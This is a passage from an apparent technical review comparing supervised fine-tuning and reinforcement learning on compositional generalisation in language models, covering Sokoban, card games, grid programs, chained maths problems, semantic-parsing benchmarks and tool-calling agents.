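| SFT on chains of thought, varied instructions | 97% / 95% | 93% / 93% | 89% / 89% |
| RL after brief SFT | 76% / 18% | 87% / 83% | 80% / 76% |

Varied instructions almost completely fixed the failures on Sokoban, and they also helped in the card game when face cards counted as 7. But they did almost nothing on the test that Chu's team used, shown in the last column. Lin and colleagues write that varied instructions resolve the failures Chu's team reported, but Lin's own card results do not support this.

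The last column differs from the one before it because it requires arithmetic with numbers above 10, which the training hands never contained. A chain of thought helped even when the instructions stayed fixed. This makes sense because there are so few possible hands. With face cards worth 10, four cards have at most 715 different sets of values, so the team's 10,000 demonstrations would cover each about 14 times on average. A model that sees only finished formulas can get far by remembering which formula goes with which hand, but this doesn't help when a hand contains a 13.

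Lin's team also tried penalising SFT for moving too far from the starting model, since other researchers have attributed RL's better generalisation to its smaller changes to the model. With the strongest penalty on weight changes, Llama's success with renamed Sokoban moves rose from zero to between 48% and 67%, but its success with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. The penalty was therefore a poor substitute for varied data.

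### A changed rule is not a harder combination

None of the changed rules requires more composition. A hand with a king worth 13 still takes three operations, and a Sokoban puzzle with renamed moves has the same solution as before. These tests measure whether a model follows unfamiliar instructions, sometimes with unfamiliar numbers. The experiments behind the slogan are therefore only indirect evidence about whether SFT can teach a model to combine known skills.

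Lin and colleagues ran separate tests that do bear on it. A fifth card adds an operation and many more ways to arrange the others. With a second box, the model must plan one set of pushes without blocking another, and a larger grid requires longer plans. Hands with numbers from 14 to 19 are also harder, but only because the numbers are new. Training included none of these variations. Qwen's scores are again listed first, followed by Llama's.

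| Training | 10 × 10 grid, one box | 6 × 6 grid, two boxes | 10 × 10 grid, two boxes | Numbers 14–19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 64% / 53% | 35% / 30% | 19% / 8% | 2% / 2% | 0% / 1% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 53% / 47% | 33% / 18% | 9% / 12% | 3% / 4% | 1% / 0% |
| SFT on chains of thought | 53% / 60% | 57% / 58% | 28% / 24% | 80% / 80% | 26% / 18% |
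| SFT on chains of thought, varied instructions | 74% / 67% | 58% / 58% | 40% / 30% | 84% / 82% | 29% / 23% |
| RL after brief SFT | 34% / 18% | 36% / 5% | 10% / 2% | 69% / 65% | 22% / 37% |

Varied instructions alone did not improve scores on harder puzzles and mostly lowered them slightly. Chains of thought helped a great deal on Sokoban with two boxes and on the card game with five cards. On the larger Sokoban grid with one box, they lowered Qwen's score from 64% to 53%, but this drop went away when the team also varied the instructions.

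SFT beat RL throughout the Sokoban experiments, but the RL runs were poor. The reward was for matching an expert's move, so a different move that also solved the puzzle earned only the small credit for correct formatting. This made the training closer to imitation than to the RL in the other experiments. After RL, Llama solved just 43% of puzzles of the kind it had trained on, compared with 99% after SFT on chains of thought. Because it did so poorly on its training task, its results are weak evidence about how RL generalises.

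The card game is a better test because both RL models solved over 90% of ordinary hands. On five-card hands, the best SFT recipe beat RL with Qwen (29% against 22%) but lost with Llama (23% against 37%). Good SFT data therefore closed most of the gap that answer-only data had left, but neither method led consistently on five-card hands, the card test closest to composition.

The chains of thought also came from RL. Lin's team trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task, sampled 16 solutions per question, and kept the correct ones. The results show that SFT can pass on a procedure that RL has already refined, but they don't show that SFT would have worked without RL.

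The team also chose the checkpoint with the best average across the test scores. SFT on answers improved briefly on new instructions before collapsing, so this choice hides part of the collapse. A separate validation set would have been fairer to every method.

### Unseen maps and longer routes

Tong and colleagues separated the effects of training data, training method and inference strategy. They trained small transformers from scratch on random walks over several grid maps, so that the models learned which points connect. They then fine-tuned the models on shortest paths from one map. Each question gives a start and an end, and the model answers with a string of moves such as "E S E", with no reasoning first.

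On other maps, where the models had seen random walks but no shortest paths, they found the shortest route more than 90% of the time if it took no more than 20 moves, as in the training routes. They failed increasingly often on longer routes. To find out why, the team split each long route in two and asked the models for each half separately.

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
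| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct | 84.6% | 79.6% |
| Whole route correct, when both halves are | 81.1% | 58.9% |

On the longest routes, the models could usually solve both halves but often failed to produce the whole route. The team calls this "recursive instability", meaning that as the route grows, the model becomes less reliable at applying a rule it knows. There may also be a simpler cause, since asking for the halves separately gives the model a point along the way that it otherwise has to find itself.

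#### What the data determined

For a fixed number of training examples, more questions worked better than more answers per question. A small training set with one solution per question gave 94% on new maps, while 32 solutions to each of far fewer questions gave 82%. Hou and colleagues found that extra solutions made SFT generalise better, but they kept the questions fixed and let the dataset grow. Their extra solutions also contained different methods, whereas two shortest paths between the same points are variations on one method.

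Tong's team also varied coverage, the share of points on the training map that appeared in questions, and diversity, the number of destinations paired with each starting point. Increasing diversity from its lowest to its highest level raised success on new maps from 8% to 29% at 4% coverage, and from 47% to 91% at 32% coverage. Coverage limited how high success could go, and a modest amount of diversity was enough to get near that limit.

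The team found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 mathematics problems per category. Here coverage meant the number of different sets of operations. On problems about profit and gain, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% with high coverage, to 74% with high diversity and to 72% with ten solutions per question.

None of this fixed the failures on long routes, but adding a few longer examples did. For routes of 30 moves, adding routes of 32 or 34 moves, about 1% of the data, raised success to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 or 24 moves helped little even at 12% of the data, and adding routes of 80 moves lowered success. The fix needs little extra data, but once training includes routes of 32 moves, testing on 30 no longer measures whether the model can handle routes longer than any it was trained on.

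#### What RL added

The RL runs started from partly trained SFT models and rewarded only a correct shortest path. RL never beat the best SFT model on new maps or longer routes, but its performance held steady when training continued for many epochs, while SFT overfitted and declined sharply. The two methods made nearly the same kinds of error.

Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised success, but success still declined with length. RL with this sampling only matched SFT with a single greedy answer. Tong and colleagues conclude that data coverage determines what a model can do and that RL mainly protects against overfitting. They suggest that RL helps most when a good answer is hard to produce but easy to check. In their task, a program can compute the best route directly, so SFT had ideal examples from the start.

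The conclusion fits the setting tested, but that setting lacked two things that helped RL elsewhere. The models wrote no intermediate steps, and in the arithmetic chains, RL on answers alone never improved. The RL questions also stayed within 20 moves, so RL never rewarded the models for handling longer routes. The models were small, with eight layers and no pretraining on ordinary text. The results are good evidence that RL adds little when the data are clean and the model answers directly, but much weaker evidence about models that reason in writing.

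### What a fair SFT baseline needs

Varying the instructions is the easiest requirement to meet. If a test changes the wording or the rules, the SFT data and RL prompts should vary them too. Otherwise the comparison measures how closely the model attends to the prompt. The Sokoban results suggest that a lack of variation in training can by itself reduce a competent model's score to zero.

Worked steps matter more for composition. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that Chu's team trained without long chains of thought. Ren's team fine-tuned the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base only on long solutions to Countdown puzzles, and its score on AIME24 competition problems rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on varied mathematics problems with the reasoning removed raised it only to 17%. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, barely gained from the Countdown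 solutions, so even good traces do not suit every model. The steps must also be a useful size, as we saw with the models trained on pairs of arithmetic operations.

Such data take time to learn. On several benchmarks outside mathematics, Ren and colleagues found that scores first fell and then recovered past their starting level, so a comparison that stops after one pass can make SFT look worse than it is. With the same number of updates, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on a graduate-level science test, against 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. Training too aggressively still hurt performance, but mainly when the team combined a high, constant learning rate with 16 passes.

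Matching the data for SFT and RL requires the same number of solutions as well as the same questions. When Hou and colleagues gave SFT as many solutions as RL had rollouts, the gap closed for Qwen2.5-7B. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, RL averaged 42.5 on tasks outside mathematics, and SFT with matched data reached 42.1 when trained on solutions from the RL-trained model. SFT reached only 39.7 when trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B, even though that model is stronger. These tests measured transfer from mathematics to other subjects, not the ability to combine skills in new ways.

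The choice of questions can also matter. GRPO learns only from questions that the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others, so it automatically concentrates on those of medium difficulty. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering SFT data to close the gap in models that process images. Hou's team found some support for this in text, where SFT on about 10,000 questions that the model had solved during RL generalised better than SFT on about 15,000 that included harder ones.

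Hou and colleagues also analysed a one-layer network trained on problems that have K valid methods each. SFT generalised to a method that made up at least 1/log K of the solutions, but had at most a 50% chance of answering correctly with a method that made up 1/K or less. RL learned all the methods equally. However, RL follows the exact average reward in this analysis, so it never has to find a rare method by sampling, which is the hard part in practice.

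Equal compute is the hardest condition to define. Chu's team counted the compute used for sampling as well as training, and estimated that RL on the card game sampled six tokens for every token it trained on. By their formula, sampling a token takes a third as much compute as training on one, so RL used three times as much compute per training token as SFT. At equal compute, SFT therefore trained on about three times as many tokens. Because the SFT data covered one rule and showed no working, this extra training probably strengthened the habit that hurt the model's performance.

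A comparison of SFT and RL should also count the compute used to produce the data. Lin's team describe SFT as needing much less compute than RL, but their best SFT data required an RL run on each task and 16 samples per question. Hou's team matched the compute used for training updates, but some of their data also came from a model already trained with RL. If no such model is available, the compute for SFT includes training one.

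The five-card test could better show how much of the gap comes from weak supervised data. Both methods would start from the same model and train on the same hands with varied rules. A teacher that had no RL on the card game would write the chains of thought, and the compute used to generate them would count towards SFT's total. Any lead that RL kept on five cards would then be hard to attribute to the SFT data.

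## Grid programs: when reinforcement learning adds no new compositions

Better examples closed much of the gap between SFT and RL in the card game, and they accounted for nearly all the improvement on a programming task. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ellen Ma and Nikhil Anand taught models to write short programs that transform coloured grids. About a hundred well-chosen two-step examples enabled the models to solve new two-step tasks. RL barely improved on that result and never enabled the models to solve tasks that needed deeper programs.

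### Writing a program from three examples

In each task, the model sees three pairs of input and output grids and must write a program that turns each input into its output. A grid is a small table of whole numbers that stand for colours. The programs draw on 119 operations from a language called arc-dsl, such as rotating, recolouring and cropping. A program counts as correct only if it also gives the right output for 22 further inputs not shown in the prompt.

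One example is hupscale(rot90(I), width(I)), which rotates the grid I a quarter turn clockwise and then stretches it sideways by a factor equal to its original width. If the rows of I are 1 2 and 3 4, the rotation gives 3 1 and 4 2, and stretching by 2 gives 3 3 1 1 and 4 4 2 2. The program has three operations but depth 2, because rot90 and width do not depend on each other.

As in Countdown, the model has to find the plan itself. The main model, Qwen3-8B, could not solve any of these tasks before fine-tuning, so whatever it could do afterwards came from post-training. Ma and Anand turned off its thinking mode, so it wrote the program straight away.

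### Two steps that amount to one

Some two-step programs have the same effect as a single operation, and Ma and Anand call these structurally reducible. For example, flipping the earlier grid with rows 1 2 and 3 4 left to right gives 2 1 and 4 3, and then flipping it top to bottom gives 4 3 and 2 1. A single half-turn gives the same result, so a model can solve this task with the half-turn and learn nothing about combining operations. A program that rotates a grid and also recolours it is irreducible, because no single operation in the language does both.

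The three example pairs can also fit a simpler program than the one that produced them. Suppose a program mirrors the grid and then recolours it, but every grid in the prompt happens to be symmetrical. Recolouring alone then explains all three pairs. The team calls this observational reducibility.

To remove the first kind, the team ran every candidate program on 29 varied grids and compared the results with those of all the one-step programs and tens of thousands of deeper ones. An early, smaller version of this comparison missed shorter equivalents for about 10% of the three-step training programs. A final check of 500 two-step training programs found only two with a shorter equivalent. To remove the second kind, the team chose the three example pairs that ruled out the most one-step answers.

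### What the examples taught

In the main comparison, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 one-step examples and 100 two-step ones, then measured pass@64 on 500 new two-step tasks.

| Two-step training programs | Example pairs chosen to rule out shortcuts | Ordinary example pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No one-step equivalent | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| One-step equivalent | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 18.3% average excludes one of seven training runs, which failed to learn. The average over all seven is 16.4%, and the order of the four conditions stays the same.

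Pass@64 fell gradually as reducible programs replaced the hundred good ones, to 13.4% when a quarter were replaced and about 1% when all were. Adding more good programs raised the score steadily, and it reached 33.6% with 250. With those 250 examples, the model solved 68% of tasks whose last operation was sideways stretching, but none that ended with cropping.

The solved tasks covered 139 of the 427 pairs of operations in the test, which Ma and Anand take as a sign that the model did not just memorise pairs. This is plausible, but 250 training programs could together contain more than 139 pairs. Separate scores for pairs in the training data and pairs absent from it would be more convincing.

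SFT also did little to help the models solve tasks with more steps than their training examples. After 250 two-step examples, the model solved about 2% of three-step tasks in 64 attempts. Adding 250 three-step examples to the original mixture raised the three-step score from 1.0% to 9.2%, but the four-step score stayed at 3% or below.

The team tried the same idea on HotpotQA, a set of questions meant to require facts from two passages. They used word overlap to separate out the questions that a single passage could answer. A smaller model trained on 500 questions that needed both passages scored 0.791 (out of 1) on new questions of that kind. Training on HotpotQA questions that one passage could answer gave 0.752, and training on ordinary one-passage questions gave 0.733. The effect is in the same direction as on grids but much weaker, partly because the model may already know some of the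 facts.

### Reinforcement learning from two starting points

The RL runs used GRPO with 64 rollouts per task and, in the main set-up, 500 tasks at each depth from 1 to 5. Four GRPO configurations, all starting from a model with only one-step SFT, left pass@64 on two-step tasks at 1% or less. These runs are weak evidence by themselves because three of them had training problems. In one, the learning rate was too low to change the model; in another, the model forgot its one-step skills; and in the third, the drift penalty was so strong that the reward fell.

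Sampling gives much better evidence. The team drew 512 programs for each of 500 two-step tasks and found no correct one in 256,000 attempts, so the average success rate on these tasks is very probably below 1 in 85,000. A training run with five passes over 500 two-step tasks and 64 rollouts per task in each pass makes 160,000 attempts. At the starting success rate, that would produce fewer than two correct programs on average, which left GRPO with almost nothing to learn from.

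Starting from the model that had seen a hundred good two-step examples, RL raised pass@64 by only 2.1 percentage points, and the advantage disappeared by 512 attempts. The team first estimated a gain of 4.6 points, but they had used the same samples to pick the best checkpoint, and fresh samples cut the estimate by more than half. Starting from a stronger model that had seen 250 two-step examples, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. PPO did no better, and neither method detectably improved scores at depths 3 and 4. A Llama model gained 2.75 points at depth 2 but showed no reliable gain at greater depths.

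The main GRPO run sampled about 2.4 million programs to gain 2.1 points, while 150 more worked examples raised SFT's score by about 15 points.

One run came closer to the string-function experiment by using only two-step tasks for RL. Pass@1 rose more than fivefold, from 2% to 11%, while pass@64 fell from 24% to 18%, so a test with one attempt per task would have shown only the improvement. If all the successes after RL came from 18% of the tasks, the model solved those tasks on about 60% of its attempts. It had become more reliable but could solve fewer tasks, the same trade-off that Yue and colleagues found on mathematics benchmarks. Ma and Anand describe the run as a collapse, and they stopped it after 373 of 3,500 planned steps.

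### Rewards for partial success

A model learns little from a reward it almost never earns, so the team tried two that were easier to earn. One gave a wrong program 0.3 points if part of it matched an intermediate result of the reference program. On tasks of two or more steps, the share of rollouts that earned this credit doubled from 18% to 36%, but pass@64 at depths 2 and 3 did not measurably change.

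The other reward gave a wrong program up to 0.3 points according to how many of the hidden outputs it got right. At the start, 79% of the failed attempts on these tasks were one-step programs, and by the end none were. The model still solved no more tasks than it did with the ordinary reward. On the string functions, by contrast, much of the gain seemed to come from the model no longer stopping after one function.

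RL on three-step tasks alone, starting from the model trained with two-step examples, also brought almost no improvement. Each batch of 2,048 rollouts contained at most one success, so at most one of its 32 groups gave GRPO anything to learn from. After 150 training steps, pass@64 at depth 3 was 1.2%, compared with 1.0% before.

Ma and Anand do not rule out that RL could work here. They tested standard GRPO and PPO, without exploration bonuses or a learned model that scores each step. Their largest model had 32 billion parameters, and the main runs allowed no reasoning before the answer.

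### Chained problems in a renamed number system

*Select and Improve* found a similar dependence on earlier examples in a task where the model does write out its work. Akshay Krishnamurthy, Audrey Huang and Nived Rajaraman used arithmetic modulo 11 and gave the numbers 0 to 10 new names in every problem, to keep Qwen2.5-1.5B from relying on sums it had already learned.

In a two-part problem, with the names replaced by ordinary numbers, the first part might be 5 × x = 5, so x = 1. The second might be x + y = 1, so y = 0. Each part is easy, but the model has to carry the answer from the first into the second.

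The team first used SFT to train some models on single problems of two to five steps, and others on a mixture that also contained two-part chains. RL on chains of three to five parts then improved only the models that had seen two-part chains. The team acknowledges that the string-function model of Yuan and colleagues needed no such examples.

Missing rewards cannot fully explain this failure. There are only 11 possible answers, so guessing alone would produce at least one correct answer in about 53% of groups of eight rollouts. But according to Kong and colleagues' enrichment formula, the model cannot learn from these rewards to carry an answer forward if it never does so in its rollouts.

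### How common a solution has to be

Learning theorists have tried to work out how rare a good solution can be before RL becomes impractical. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) consider this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their learner can see a model's responses only by sampling them. Let π₀ be the starting model and π* the best model that training could reach. They measure coverage by

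C = max π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

over all questions x and responses y. If π* gives some correct solution half the time and π₀ gives it once in 100,000 samples, C is at least 50,000. Smaller values mean better coverage. Foster and his co-authors prove that, in the worst case, a learner that checks only a small share of the possible responses needs at least roughly

min(C, e^(R/β))

samples, where R is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting away from π₀. The second term is there because the penalty limits how far the best model can move. It can multiply the probability of any response by at most e^(R/β), which is about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1.

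The proof hides one good response among many useless ones. The learner can try parameter settings until one makes the good response likely, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of features that describe a response. The alternative is to sample from π₀ until the good response turns up. Active exploration can reduce the number of answers the learner has to check, but it cannot avoid the sampling.

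Ma and Anand explain their result by arguing that the SFT data determine which solutions the model can reach, and that RL cannot restore what SFT left out. Their measurements fit this explanation well for the model with one-step SFT. They computed the probability each model gave to the reference programs, token by token. For a program of 20 tokens, about the length the models wrote, these figures imply a typical probability of roughly 1 in 10³⁰ after one-step SFT and 1 in 38,000 after a hundred good two-step examples. Some programs are far more likely, but no practical amount of sampling would find a program with a probability of 1 in 10³⁰.

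However, the theorem describes a worst case. It concerns a simple class of models, like a network in which only the last layer can change, and its hard example has only one question. Real training runs use many questions, and reward on the easy ones can lead the model to produce solutions to the hard ones more often, as it did in Abdulsalam and colleagues' symbol-rewriting task.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) replace the single worst ratio with a curve. For a reference distribution π of good solutions and a trained model π̂, they define

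Cov_N = Pr(π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N), with y drawn from π

Cov_N is the share of good solutions that the model is at least N times less likely to produce than the reference is. Suppose the reference has one solution per task, and the model has a 1 in 50 chance of producing it on 60% of tasks and a 1 in 100,000 chance on the rest. Then Cov₆₄ is 40%. A few hundred samples per task would solve nearly all of the 60% and almost none of the others.

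Chen and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for success when a system draws about N samples and keeps the best one. For RL methods like GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. They also assume that the training data include good solutions to the task.

They found that a model's loss can be a poor guide to its coverage. In a graph-reasoning task, the fit to the data distribution kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. Similarly, two of 24 SFT runs on the grids reached a low training loss and wrote confident answers but solved fewer than 5% of two-step tasks. Someone who chooses a starting point for RL by its loss could therefore pick a bad one.

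### Problems just out of reach

If RL depends on coverage, it should work best on problems that a model solves occasionally. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested this with 100-million-parameter models, which they trained from scratch on 10 billion tokens of word problems about zoos, schools and film festivals. Each problem took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right. Within 128 attempts, the model could solve nearly all problems with 2 to 10 operations, some with 11 to 14, and almost none with 15 to 20.

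They then ran GRPO on problems of different lengths. On lengths that pretraining had covered, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. RL on problems with 17 to 20 operations hardly raised the reward. RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations improved pass@128 on those lengths and on longer problems, by up to 42 percentage points. The team calls this range the "edge of competence" and recommends training on problems that the model fails with one attempt but solves within many. As the model improves, harder problems move into that range.

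*Select and Improve* has a matching result. One group of its models had learned only to work backwards from an answer. They scored 39% on problems of 6 to 9 steps that suited this method. More RL on the lengths they already knew lowered this to 26%, while RL on the longer problems raised it to 96%.

The gain from RL also depends on pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue varied the share of harder problems in pretraining, then ran the same RL on problems with 11 to 14 operations. The gain was largest, at 22 points on the longest problems, when 20% of the pretraining problems came from the hard end of the pretraining range. It shrank when that share was higher, because the model could already do much of what RL would have taught it. On the grids, too, RL gained less the better the SFT model was.

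Rewards for correct steps also helped in this task, adding 4 to 5 points to pass@1 on the longest problems. This differs from Ma and Anand's result with partial credit, probably because these models already knew the individual steps well.

### Why the string functions turned out differently

The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Starting point for RL | Correct rollouts before RL | Written steps | Did RL extend composition? |
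|---|---|---|---|
| String functions, learned singly | Some at depth 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Grid programs, one-step SFT | None in 256,000 | No | No |
| Grid programs, two-step SFT | Under 2% at depth 2 | No | Slightly at depth 2, not beyond |
| Renamed numbers, no chains in SFT | About 1 in 11 by luck | Yes | No |
| Renamed numbers, two-part chains in SFT | Probably more than luck | Yes | Yes |
| Word problems, 11–14 operations | Some | Yes | Yes |
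| Word problems, 17–20 operations | Almost none | Yes | No |

Early success explains a good deal of this, including both cases with no correct rollouts, but it does not explain the grid model with two-step SFT. That model solved about 2% of two-step tasks with one attempt and 20% with 64, so these tasks were at the edge of its competence, yet RL gained only 2 points. A small training set may be part of the reason. The RL data had 500 two-step tasks, which the main run went through about 15 times, while Zhang, Neubig and Yue used about 200,000 samples.

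The lack of written steps is another likely reason. The grid models wrote programs of about 20 tokens and had to compare the grids and choose the operations before the first token. RL on bare answers also brought no improvement on the arithmetic chains of Matsutani and colleagues. But results got worse when Ma and Anand added reasoning to the SFT examples. With 250 two-step examples, pass@64 was 23% to 26% with reasoning and 33% without. RL then added 3 to 4 points, which still left these models behind those trained without reasoning.

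But a script had generated that reasoning from templates, and the models copied its form while misreading colours, or naming one operation in the reasoning and using another in the program. In a separate run the team switched thinking on during RL, but the model had learned to answer briefly and kept doing so. These experiments don't test a model that tries out a program on the grids, sees that it fails and tries another. Writing out steps is not enough by itself, though, because the models in *Select and Improve* did so and still needed to have seen chains.

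Ma and Anand favour a different explanation. They argue that in other studies pretraining had probably already supplied the skills, so post-training could bring them out, whereas their own models were trained from scratch. Abdulsalam and colleagues raised a similar doubt about the string functions. But general pretraining cannot be essential. Zhang, Neubig and Yue and *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* both trained models only on synthetic problems, and RL still took those models beyond what they could do before.

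The amount of practice with the parts seems more important. Yuan's model had about 116,000 examples of 25 string functions, or more than 4,000 for each. The grid model had only 450 one-step examples in all, and these could not cover every operation because some never form a complete one-step task. Finding a grid's width, for instance, gives a number rather than a grid. Of the 52 operations in the two-step programs, only 17 appeared in the one-step data. The one-step model had therefore never practised most of the operations, so applying RL to it did not test whether RL can combine known skills. After training on the two-step examples, the model solved 25% of tasks whose last operation it had also seen in one-step examples and 13% of the rest.

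## Chained mathematics problems and language benchmarks

Most of the comparisons so far use tasks built to control which combinations a model had seen. More natural data rarely allow such control, so evidence about unseen combinations outside these tasks is scarcer and harder to interpret. Researchers have come closest to such tests on natural data by chaining existing mathematics problems and by applying RL to established language benchmarks.

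### Joining two problems

Xu, Bai and colleagues (*Composition-RL*, 2026) built chains from MATH, a set of about 12,000 training problems. In one pair, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The values are 5 and 2, so the answer is 7. The second is to simplify 2((5p + 1) − 2p · 4) + (4 − 1 ÷ 3)(6p − 9), which gives 16p − 31.

The team joined them by using a language model to name the first answer X, replace the 1 in 5p + 1 with Y, and add the statement that Y is 6 less than X. X is 7, so Y is 1 and the second problem keeps its original answer, which means nobody has to work out a new one.

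In terms of Y, the expression simplifies to 16p + 2Y − 33. A model that finds only n = 5 would take X as 5 and Y as −1, answer 16p − 35 and get no reward. The reward for the final answer therefore also depends on the intermediate one, and RL should make correct first answers more common, as the enrichment formula of Kong and colleagues predicts.

A model that recognised the second problem could fill in the missing number from memory and skip the first. This seems to have been rare, since only 0.43% of the analysed rollouts reached the right final answer with a wrong intermediate one.

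### What chaining adds to RL

Chaining also gives the model more problems it can learn from. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem that it solves in every rollout, and when the team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on single MATH problems, the share of such problems soon reached about 75%. Joining two easy problems often produces one that the model sometimes fails.

The team trained four models with RL on single problems or on pairs, for the same number of updates. The table gives average accuracy on four competition-level mathematics tests and on chains of three problems, which are longer than any in training.

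| Qwen3 model | Competition tests, RL on single problems | Competition tests, RL on pairs | Chains of three, RL on single problems | Chains of three, RL on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.2% | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 23.9% | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 25.7% | 31.8% | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 15.5% | 29.8% | 58% | 78% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with model size. The competition scores fit this, but the jump at 30 billion parameters is largely due to a weak baseline, which scored below the 4-billion-parameter model. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only part of its network for each token, which may have made it harder to train. On chains of three problems, however, the two smallest models gained the most.

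The link between the problems seems to matter. After RL on 12,000 linked pairs, the smallest model averaged 30.3% over six tests, including two outside mathematics. It averaged 28.1% after RL on about as many single problems, and 24.8% after RL on the same pairs placed side by side without a link. When the linked pairs included the intermediate value, it averaged 28.0%, so the gain appears to depend on the model working out that value.

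The team also inspected 40 cases in which the original model solved both problems separately but failed on the pair. In 22 of them, it made an error in connecting the two, such as carrying over the wrong value. After RL on pairs, the model failed 13 of the 40 cases, 7 of them because of such errors. Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because the team chose only cases that the original model had failed, and it would probably have solved a few on a second attempt.

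These experiments compare RL with and without chaining and do not include SFT. They are good evidence about which problems to use for RL, but they can't show that SFT on chained solutions would have done worse. Such solutions would be fairly easy to produce by joining worked solutions to the two problems.

### Longer chains of easier problems

An earlier paper, *h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern in chains of school-level word problems from GSM8K. In one chain, a babysitter's earnings determine the price of a wallet, and the amount still needed for the wallet determines the length of a letter. Qwen2.5-3B solved 83% of single questions but only 35% of pairs. It would have solved about 69% of pairs if its errors on the two questions had been independent.

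RL on single questions raised accuracy on chained pairs to only 39%, while RL that moved gradually from single questions to chains of five raised it to 59%. Accuracy on chains of five rose from 3.6% to 9.8%. Training on chains of five from the start did not help, probably because the model solved too few of them to learn from.

The gradual training also helped on chains of six to eight problems, longer than any in training, but accuracy there was still below 4%. On the AIME24 competition problems, the score rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, or from about 1.5 of the 30 problems to about 3.2. The main comparison adds to the evidence that RL needs composed problems, but it again has no SFT model, so it doesn't show whether SFT could also learn to combine skills.

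### Language benchmarks for unseen combinations

Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, made the missing comparison on four benchmarks that turn ordinary language into a formal sequence:

- SCAN is Lake and Baroni's command language. The test sets contain either longer action sequences than those in training or new combinations with "turn left".
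- COGS turns sentences into logical descriptions of who did what.
- GeoQuery turns questions about geography into database queries. The test sets contain either new query patterns or longer queries.
- CFQ turns questions about facts, such as who directed a film, into database queries. Its three test sets reuse familiar parts in combinations very different from those in training.

All the test combinations are new, but training covers their parts and the rules for joining them. Fu and Liu compared SFT with GRPO under two rewards. The binary reward requires the whole output to match the correct one. The composite reward gives credit for using the right parts and for arranging them in the right pattern. For "jump twice and turn left", the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN. An output of JUMP LTURN LTURN would get full marks for its parts and two thirds of the marks for its pattern, because two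 of the three positions match.

The table gives the percentage of outputs that matched exactly, averaged over three runs, for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Test | Llama: SFT | Llama: RL, binary | Llama: RL, composite | Qwen: SFT | Qwen: RL, binary | Qwen: RL, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 23.4 | 18.4 | 22.7 | 21.8 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 |
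| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new patterns | 50.4 | 52.5 | 52.1 | 73.7 | 75.3 | 77.9 |
| GeoQuery, longer queries | 43.2 | 45.9 | 46.2 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 33.8 |
| CFQ, average | 81.1 | 83.1 | 83.9 | 78.7 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

RL did better in every row, but most of the gains are small. On GeoQuery, which has fewer than 300 test questions per set, a difference of two points is about six questions. The largest gains came on SCAN's longer outputs, mostly those of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training limit of 22.

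RL from scratch was unstable, so Fu and Liu first trained the models with some SFT. The comparison therefore measures what RL adds after SFT and doesn't test RL as a replacement for it.

The composite reward had no consistent advantage over the binary one. Partial credit also did not help on the grid programs, although the models there rarely earned the full reward, while the models here often did.

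### Copying frequent combinations

Fu and Liu argue that SFT models fall back on combinations that were common in training. They took the wrong outputs on CFQ and GeoQuery, removed every run of three consecutive pieces that also appeared in the correct answer, and counted how often the remaining runs occurred in the training data. The remaining runs from the SFT models' mistakes were more common there than those from the RL models' mistakes.

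This fits the argument but doesn't prove that copying caused the mistakes. The two groups of wrong outputs come from different questions, since RL had already corrected some of the SFT models' errors. On CFQ, the composite reward also reduced copying more than the binary reward did, yet accuracy was less than a point higher on average.

On SCAN's longer outputs, the SFT model solved 11.0% of problems with one attempt (pass@1) and 23.8% with ten (pass@10). The model trained by RL with the composite reward solved 23.9% and 24.4%. RL made the model much more likely to succeed on its first attempt at problems it could already solve within ten, but barely increased the number it could solve within ten. By contrast, RL's lead on the deeper string-function problems grew with the number of attempts.

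### Larger models and working agents

No study published by early December 2026 seems to compare SFT and RL on controlled new combinations of skills in a large, recently trained model. The closest evidence comes from agents, models that act by calling software tools or typing commands. This evidence includes He and colleagues' small function-calling pilot and Kong and colleagues' comparison of skill sequences in Qwen3 solutions.

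Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, trained six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on three tool-calling datasets and a mixture of them. SFT did best in 15 of 18 cases where the training and test data came from the same dataset. RL did best in 29 of the 54 cases they count as transfer, but its average lead over SFT was under one point.

Eighteen of those 54 cases used the mixture, which includes the test dataset. RL did best in 25 of the other 36, with an average lead of about 1.4 points, but individual results ranged from 34 points behind SFT to 29 points ahead. The study tests whether training carries over to a different style of dataset, so a new combination of known calls is at most one of the differences between the training and test data.

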